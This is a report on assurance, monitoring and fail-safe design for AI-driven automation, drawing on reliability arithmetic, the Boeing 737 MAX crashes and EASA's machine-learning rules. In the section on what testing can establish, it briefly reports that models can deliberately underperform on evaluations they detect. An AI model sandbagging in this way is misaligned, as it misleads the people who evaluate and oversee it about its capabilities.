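# Safe execution in automated sectors: assurance, monitoring and fail-safe design for AI-driven automation

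## Basic terms and arithmetic of safe automation

Safe automation means giving tasks to machines in such a way that a wrong or manipulated action does not cause serious harm. It draws on safety engineering, which deals with accidents, and on computer security, which deals with deliberate interference. Engineers in both fields learned to work with machines and programs that follow fixed rules. They now also have to deal with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which learn their behaviour from data and which nobody can check line by line.

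A sector automates when most of its firms automate the same tasks, often with products from the same few suppliers, and their staff move from doing the work to watching it. In industry, machine-learning models run on some of the controllers beside pumps and valves, where they look for early signs of a fault in sensor data and predict when a machine will need maintenance, according to CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia. Large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) mostly work further from the machinery, on business processes, but in some areas they are moving closer to it. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points to chemistry, where AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task by taking actions through tools) already plan and run physical experiments.

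Automation makes errors more frequent because even a small error rate produces many errors at high volume. A clerk who gets one payment in 10,000 wrong and handles 50 a day makes a mistake about every 200 working days. Software with the same error rate that handles a million payments a day makes about 100 mistakes daily. Errors can also take effect faster. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that where an AI system directly influences the control of equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Automated errors are also more alike. Clerks make many different mistakes, and colleagues catch some of them, but copies of one program tend to make the same mistake on the same input, so a copy used to check the others will probably miss it too.

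Such an error can occur even when no single component seems to have failed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair. The terms of safety engineering therefore apply to whole systems, including people.

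### The vocabulary

Safety is freedom from physical or other serious harm. A gas boiler that cuts off the gas when its flame goes out is safer than one that does not. Security is protection against people who deliberately interfere with a system, as a lock protects a house. The two can conflict. A fire exit should open easily for everyone inside, but this also makes it easier for an accomplice to let a burglar in.

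Accidental failures and deliberate attacks require different arithmetic. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks because valves do not fail deliberately. An attacker looks for the one input in a billion that causes harm and then supplies it every time. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular that is aviation's main guidance on failure probabilities, excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers must consider. Its probability limits cover accidents, so a system can meet all of them and still be easy to attack.

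A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. Its rating depends on how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Ice on a doorstep is a hazard even before anyone slips. Ice at the top of a steep staircase may be no more likely to make someone slip, but it ranks higher because the fall would be worse.

Assurance is justified confidence, built from evidence, that a system does what it should and nothing dangerous. The buyer of a used car gets a little assurance from the seller's word and much more from the service record and an independent inspection. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes verification from validation, which people often confuse. Engineers verify a system by checking it against its requirements and validate it by checking whether it meets the user's needs. A smoke alarm that sounds at exactly the specified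 density of smoke passes verification, but it fails validation if it hangs in a bathroom where steam sets it off at every shower and the owner eventually takes out the battery.

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm, such as a lift standing still with its brake on. A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when it fails. On many lawnmowers, the user has to hold down a bar to keep the blade turning, so the blade stops if the user trips and lets go. An interlock is a mechanism, separate from normal control, that blocks or stops a dangerous action when a set condition occurs. For example, the interlock in a microwave oven cuts the power when the door is opened.

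Some systems have no safe state within reach. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure because stopping would be dangerous. Cars, for example, have two separate hydraulic brake circuits, so if one leaks, the driver can still brake with the other. This kind of protection is more expensive, and guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, shows why. Cutting the power to a process is a passive action that needs almost nothing to succeed, whereas emergency cooling is active and has to run. It therefore depends on electricity, water and other supplies, which become part of the safety system and must be just as reliable.

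### How rare is rare enough

The more severe a failure is, the less often engineers allow it to happen. The FAA allows a minor failure condition, such as one that slightly raises the crew's workload, to occur up to about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit for a major one, which significantly reduces safety margins and may injure people, is about once in 100,000 hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a hazardous one, which causes serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people, and about once in a billion for a catastrophic one, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

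The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined. It then assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and gives each a hundredth of the allowance, which is less than one per billion hours. The 100 is a round assumption, so the result is not a precise measurement of acceptable risk.

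The FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks it is, with narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or need extremely rare conditions. It also counts any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent of each other.

Chemical plants and other industrial sites use a different scale. Many of their safety functions do nothing for months and then have to work immediately, so engineers rate them by the probability that they fail when needed. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the probability band for each level as follows.

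| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose a tank would overflow once a year without protection. With a SIL 2 shut-off function, it would overflow once in 100 to 1,000 years. These figures apply to functions that act about once a year or less. For functions that work continuously, engineers use a failure rate per hour. HSE accepts no claim for these functions better than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, the same number as in aviation.

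Human operators can be rated on the same scale. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action about once in 10 demands. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, this may improve to once in 100. Relying on a person to correct the machine is therefore about as reliable as a SIL 1 function, and often less so. To do better, engineers combine several layers of protection and multiply their failure probabilities, which is valid only if the layers fail independently.

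### Why a second channel helps less than it should

Suppose two channels, such as two sensors that can each close a valve, each fail once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 demands.

Now suppose 10% of each channel's failures come from a cause that the two share, such as a failed power supply or a technician who calibrated both sensors wrongly. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate protections at once. The shared cause disables both channels with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The probability that both fail by coincidence, from separate causes, is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, which is about eleven times the figure for independent channels.

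By the same calculation, adding a third sensor with the same shared cause lowers the total failure probability only to 1.0 in 1,000, because the shared part does not change. Keeping two sensors but cutting the shared fraction from 10% to 1% lowers it to about 0.2 in 1,000. This is why HSE puts so much weight on physical separation, independent power and equipment of different makes or technologies.

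Separation works much better for hardware than for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA accepted that computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies can fail almost independently. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and separating the computers doesn't stop two programmers from misreading the same paragraph of a specification. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that vote on each output, where each program fails once in a million runs. At one run per second, and with independent failures, the voted system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, it could fail anywhere between never and about once in 100 hours.

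Butler and Finelli recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers have confirmed the result, though some have disputed how much such experiments can prove.

Copies of an AI model are even less independent. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks through pairs of agents, with one agent handing its work to the other. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. If two channels that each fail once in 100 demands overlapped that much, they would fail together about 9.5 times in 1,000 demands, and the second channel would prevent only about one in twenty of the first channel's failures. Part of the overlap may come from the handoff,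 since an agent that receives bad work can pass it on. But the overlap fell significantly when the second agent used a different model, so sharing a model contributes too. Using a model from a different vendor did not reduce the overlap significantly further.

Even a large group of different AI models can all fail on the same questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions wrong, about 5%. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of AI models fail together predicted only half the observed share, so measuring overlap pair by pair can badly underestimate how often all the models fail at once.

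Tunctürk and colleagues applied the common-cause calculation to three AI agents that read official web pages on chemicals and listed the hazard warnings for each substance, with a majority vote on each warning. On substances with several warnings, the agents failed on 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs. The vote failed on 1 of 70, which was much better than the worst agent but no better than the best, because two weak agents can outvote a strong one. The voter, the component that combines the agents' answers, can also fail, and adding agents cannot push the system's failure rate below the voter's own. The researchers estimate that a voter that fails on 5% of demands largely erases the vote's advantage over even the middle agent. The test covered nine substances and fairly small models, so the percentages will not carry over to other systems, but the limit set by the voter's failure rate will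 still apply.

### What testing can establish

One way to estimate the failure rate of a complete system is to test it and count the failures. If it fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 0.05. That value is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

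A clean record shows less than most people expect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, calculates that the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 clean trials, and traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The real rate may be far lower than the bound, but the clean record cannot show that.

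The rule requires about 30 demands without a failure to support a claim of SIL 1, 300 for SIL 2, 3,000 for SIL 3 and 30,000 for SIL 4. A manufacturer can stage 300 emergency shutdowns on a test bench, but a plant that relies on real emergencies and has one a year will need 300 years to record as many.

For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, the rule requires about three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 flying continuously. Butler and Finelli made the same point with a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure was more than 1.1 million years with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached the same conclusion about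 testing and extended it to other kinds of evidence, such as redundancy and a record of good engineering practice. Even in combination, these often fell short by several orders of magnitude.

Fixing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure probability had dropped from 98% per input after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

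Computers have become much faster since then, and simulation now packs a great deal of testing into a short time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) granted this but replied that the doubt moves elsewhere. After a billion simulated hours, it is still uncertain whether the simulator resembles the world and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a failure. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can afford to collect.

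The 3/*n* rule has three conditions that are hard for AI systems to meet. First, the trials must be independent. Tunctürk and colleagues ran each of their nine substances ten times per agent and acknowledge that this is worth far less than 90 separate cases. Second, the trials must resemble real use, and Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. Third, the system must stay the same. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence may no longer hold after someone changes the model, the prompt or a connected tool, and they want the affected parts tested again. If an update invalidated all earlier evidence, a system that ran continuously for a month between updates would collect about 720 hours of evidence. With no failures, that would bound its failure rate at roughly one in 240 hours.

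Engineers base safety arguments on the design as well as on test results. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can list all the states the system can be in. It asks instead for development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. It asks for more rigour when the possible outcome is worse.

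A design can also turn an untestable claim into testable ones. Suppose a catastrophe requires two separate failures in the same hour, each with a rate of one in 100,000 hours. If both parts work at the start of the hour and fail independently, the joint probability is one in 10 billion. About 300,000 failure-free hours are enough to support each part's rate, and a fleet or a large test rig can supply them. The design must still justify the assumption of independence, through separate wiring, separate power and different methods. Where one of the parts is complex software, engineers try to make the other simple enough to verify in full. For example, in runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor checks a complex controller and overrides it before it crosses a safety limit.

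Engineers disagree about how much a system's design practices prove about its reliability. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what reliability they may claim for a system after following the practices for a given SIL. Some respected engineers reject any use of probabilities for design faults and call them an invitation to self-delusion. Others argue that systems should be certified without demonstrating a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, because testing cannot show it. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups, since nobody can tell which engineering practices give more protection without asking how often the resulting systems fail. Reliability targets had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor needed a failure probability of one in 10 million per demand, while a newer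 reactor design proposed in Britain needed one in a billion.

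## Boeing 737 MAX: how a safety assessment missed a fatal hazard

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, after a flight-control function acted on false sensor readings. Boeing had considered a failure of this function before certification but rated its severity too low. Because that rating determines how much protection is required, the mistake weakened the later safety work that relied on it. The function used no AI, and on both flights the software did what its fixed rule required.

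### What MCAS did

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wings stall, losing much of their lift. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. To counter this, the company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose back down.

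MCAS did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also adjust the stabiliser, which they call trimming, so that the aircraft flies steadily without constant force on the control column. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that MCAS became active when the pilots were flying by hand, the wing flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

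The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor stuck at a high value, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots trimmed it back up. This repeated until the crew extended the flaps or disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor.

### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, but retracted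 them again. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered every push but only partly reversed the last few, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. According to the *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the trouble began after a faulty sensor was installed, and nobody fixed it because the defect log entry was incomplete. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing,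 pilots, maintenance* (2019) reports that KNKT blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The change described the symptoms of a false sensor reading and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly afterwards, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The captain only partly reversed the first MCAS nose-down push. He fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down when the crew used the cutout switches, as the FAA had instructed. The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. The crew could then trim only with a hand-turned wheel, which gets harder to turn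 as the aircraft flies faster or further out of trim. They had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the crew had reconnected the trim motor. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total deaths on the two flights to 346.

### How Boeing rated the hazard

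Boeing rated an unintended stabiliser movement by MCAS in normal flight as "major", even if it was the largest MCAS could make. The FAA allows major failures to occur 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out relying on one sensor, because the FAA bans designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic.

To support the rating, Boeing had pilots respond to a moving stabiliser in an engineering simulator. The engineers reproduced the speed and duration of an MCAS push but left out the sensor failure that might cause it. The pilots therefore saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, but without the shaking column or the airspeed and altitude alerts.

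Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on three conclusions: pilots would readily recognise the movement, they could return to level flight with either the column or the trim, and they would treat continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, a known failure with its own procedure. But MCAS moved the stabiliser intermittently, stopping after about 10 seconds or when the pilots trimmed, and then starting again.

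Boeing gave another MCAS failure, in a part of the flight range that aircraft seldom enter, the stricter rating "hazardous", which allows one failure in 10 million hours. It then factored in a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in that range, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours was enough. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities argued in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that engineers should use the one-in-1,000 figure to choose test flights, not to meet a failure target.

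### How MCAS gained authority

MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to low speeds because test pilots had found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at those speeds. The new limit was 2.5 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

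MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second. Under the old limit, the movement would have stopped after about two seconds, however slowly the crew reacted. Under the new limit, it could continue for about nine seconds, and each second the crew delayed left the aircraft further out of trim.

Boeing repeated its simulator evaluation after the change and kept the "major" rating. It considered the high-speed case the critical one, so it did not update the formal safety analysis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the low-speed version. The software the FAA certified was two revisions newer than the version Boeing had analysed.

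Boeing also decided that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would fully re-trim the aircraft after each. Suppose a crew reverses only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time. After five activations the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of position, the same as if the crew had not corrected a single activation at all. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble trimming against MCAS, a Boeing engineer wrote that he did not think this was a safety issue, except that pilots could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

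### Why one sensor seemed enough

Boeing staff asked about the single sensor twice. In December 2015 an engineer who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked by email whether its failure could affect MCAS. The following June another engineer asked what would happen if the reading was wrong, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, although it had no such safeguard. A week later, participants in a review meeting concluded that other systems would also be reacting to the failure, that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison, and that no redesign was necessary.

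The House committee's staff cite a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. But the "major" rating did not call for a second sensor, and Boeing's analysis of combined failures did not show that one was needed. Boeing had analysed only the worst sensor failure, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. It already counted this case as catastrophic before MCAS existed, so it did not repeat the analysis when it added MCAS. Nobody worked out how the failure of a single sensor, which looked less serious, would affect the whole aircraft with MCAS installed.

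Boeing's engineers also thought of MCAS as familiar, partly because a military tanker aircraft already had a function of that name. But the tanker's version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation.

The FAA had little chance to catch the error. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim function, because presenting it as new might mean "greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, on the day Boeing's managers approved the low-speed version, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 24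 engineers, while the Boeing unit that certified on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people.

The software followed its specification when it compared the angle-of-attack reading with a threshold and moved the stabiliser, so none of this required a programming error. An airliner that has just taken off cannot have an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees, but the specification did not include a check for impossible readings. The House committee's staff point out that the dives violated Boeing's broader design requirements for MCAS. The detailed rule conflicted with those requirements, and testing the code against the rule alone would not have revealed this.

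### The defence of the original process

Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations, and much of the evidence supports them. The NTSB confirmed that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, and Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the MAX had followed the proper process for changing an existing design. Boeing said that it had told regulators about the low-speed version of MCAS "on numerous occasions" and that FAA staff had watched it work during test flights. Boeing's experts and pilots had discussed repeated activation caused by a faulty sensor and judged that crews could manage it with well-known techniques. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed the certification of MCAS and, in a draft report, found gaps in what Boeing had submitted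 but no violation of the rules.

The Review did find that Boeing had not followed its own safe-design instructions for MCAS. These told engineers to try to eliminate a hazard, or to protect against it in the design, before relying on pilots. Boeing had also failed to update some certification documents to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. But if Boeing mostly followed the rules, the same mistake could be present in other aircraft, so the NTSB directed only one of its seven recommendations at the MAX. Two others asked the FAA to have the makers of all other US-certified airliners recheck any assessment that assumed an immediate, correct response from pilots, and to alert foreign regulators. The remaining four asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and for rules requiring both.

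### The redesign and the new rules

Boeing changed how MCAS uses the sensors, as it announced in a statement quoted in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*. Boeing also limited how often and how far MCAS can act. The new version is much closer to the tanker's.

| | Tanker | 737 MAX as certified in 2017 | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | At least two | One | Two, and MCAS stays off if they disagree |
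| Activation | Once | Repeated every time the reading stays high | Once per event |
| Authority | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Never more than pilots can overcome with the column |

A false reading from one sensor can no longer trigger MCAS, and the limit on MCAS's authority holds even if the sensor comparison fails. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training for its pilots.

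A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The act also ordered an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA make about pilots. In 2024 the FAA revised its rule on system safety assessments and replaced the 1988 guidance that Boeing had used, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review had called "geriatric".

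### How fast people react

The original design relied mainly on the crew to counter a false activation. FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by just over one degree in those four seconds, which Boeing expected any crew to overcome.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported these times. The three-second figure goes back to the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The guidance was also written for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. In FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study found that airline pilots also needed substantially longer than the guidance allows, even for events they expected. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only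 if it was shorter than one second.

Boeing had similar evidence from a simulator test in November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS movement and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's internal documents recorded this alongside a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The company never gave the result to the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to. The test shows that the severity of the failure depended on how quickly the crew responded, although a single result cannot show how often crews would be slow. KNKT reached a similar conclusion about the Lion Air crash. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes it as calling the assumptions about crew response "incorrect and inconsistent" with the "major" rating.

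Simultaneous alarms make a quick response less likely. The NTSB cites research and accident data indicating that competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental capacity and narrow attention, so that the pilot responds late or deals with the wrong problem first. A 1996 FAA study warned that secondary alerts can make it hard to find the original failure. French investigators described this problem in the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose crew could not connect a series of failure messages with the right procedure. Accidents are a biased sample, since crews who cope well rarely appear in accident reports. But on all three MAX flights with the sensor fault, including the one that landed safely, the pilots responded differently from what Boeing had assumed.

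The sensor fault was in effect a common-cause failure. It pushed the nose down and also set off false warnings that distracted the pilots, who were the backup for correcting it. Boeing's simulator tests left out those warnings, so they measured the pilots' performance at its best.

Even an undistracted person is a weak backup for a catastrophic hazard. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, crews must recover from all but one in 10,000 failures to keep the catastrophe rate to one in a billion hours. Airline pilots have more training than most plant operators, but they would have to be 100 times as reliable as HSE's best case for an operator, which is one failure in 100 demands.

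### Whether skill survives automation

A backup can also weaken while the automation works well. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen. They switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction, while the doctors were getting used to it.

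The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

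The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination lasted. The mix of patients had also changed. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which may partly reflect a return to normal after a good period. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination hardly changed.

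Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. To rule out other changes over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to become much better or worse within a few months. By the same reasoning, a change in attention is a more likely explanation than a loss of ability. The researchers suggest that doctors used to AI support may be less motivated and less focused without it.

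By contrast, a journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, interprets a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from working with such systems. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work under both conditions in random order. Until such trials settle the question, an employer that relies on its staff as a backup cannot assume they perform as well as they did before the automation. It would have to retest them without the automation and without warning.

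## Europe's proposed rules for approving machine learning in aviation

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for judging whether neural networks can be trusted in aviation, which it plans to finalise in 2027. A neural network calculates its output with thousands or even billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program has adjusted until the outputs match a set of examples. It contains no written rule that engineers can read and compare with the code. The software behind the 737 MAX crashes did follow such a rule, although the rule was wrong.

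ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is a useful test case. It tracks a nearby aircraft and advises no turn, a weak or strong left turn, or a weak or strong right turn. Its designers scored these five options in advance for a vast number of situations and stored the scores in lookup tables. The tables took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers, so Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to imitate them. A later research version consists of 45 small networks with about 13,000 weights each, which together fit into 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

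### Tracing code to requirements

Regulators in Europe and the United States approve conventional aircraft software under a shared standard, called DO-178C in America and ED-12C in Europe. The developer breaks each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can turn them into code, and must be able to trace every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement. Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If a line never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there, which is how developers find functions that nobody asked for.

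The amount of work depends on how bad a failure could be. Software is level A if its failure could be catastrophic, level B if hazardous, level C if major and level D if minor.

The table version of ACAS Xu suits this method. A short program finds the entries closest to the current situation and picks the option with the best score. An engineer can trace each line of the program and look up any entry. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, also uses tables. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) records that the EU amended its rules in March 2025 to allow ACAS Xa.

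In the network version, the chain breaks at the weights because the behaviour "turn right if an aircraft approaches from the left" is spread over thousands of them. Measuring which code the tests ran doesn't help either. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) also calls the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems.

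### What EASA would ask for

EASA developed its approach in two concept papers, published in December 2021 and March 2024. The second was not binding but gave applicants an early view of what EASA might expect, and the rulemaking builds on it. EASA is also using NPA 2025-07 to respond to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems.

EASA sorts systems by how much authority they have relative to their users. The levels below are roughly as EASA described them to Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026 (EASA, 2026). The examples in the last column are illustrations.

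| Level | What the AI does | In collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorting recorded near misses |
| 1 | Assists a person's analysis or decision | Advising a pilot to turn left |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Starting the turn while a pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Turning a drone that nobody is watching |

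Level 3 has two parts, depending on whether a human can still override the system. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals above Level 1 before 2035, and none for systems that humans cannot override until 2050.

EASA also considers how severe a failure would be, because a system with little authority can still cause harm. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no machine-learning component at assurance level A or B. It also does not lower the required level when the component is only a small part of a larger system. Wrong advice from a collision-avoidance system can turn an aircraft into the path of another, which would probably be classed as at least hazardous. If so, EASA would reject the ACAS Xu networks for now, however good the evidence for them.

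The applicant has to define the system's operating domain, which is the range of conditions in which it works and is allowed to be used. For the ACAS Xu networks, this includes distances up to about 60,000 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Each network produces advice for any five input numbers, including impossible ones, so a separate check, of a kind the Boeing 737 MAX lacked, has to reject inputs outside the domain.

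**Data.** Organisations must show that their training and test data represent the operating domain, keep the data sets independent of each other, and record where the data came from. The ACAS Xu networks have an unusual advantage because the tables supply as many correct answers as needed. But the tables hold scores only at fixed points, and real encounters fall between those points. A network tested only at the fixed points could behave strangely elsewhere without anyone noticing. It would also copy any mistakes in the tables.

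**Learning assurance** is EASA's counterpart to development assurance. The applicant shows, through planned and systematic work, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the resulting model performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. The applicant trains the model on the ground, then freezes it, and must be able to trace that exact version back through the training runs to the raw data. If the applicant converts the model to run on an aircraft computer, for example by rounding the weights, it must show that the conversion did not degrade the model's behaviour.

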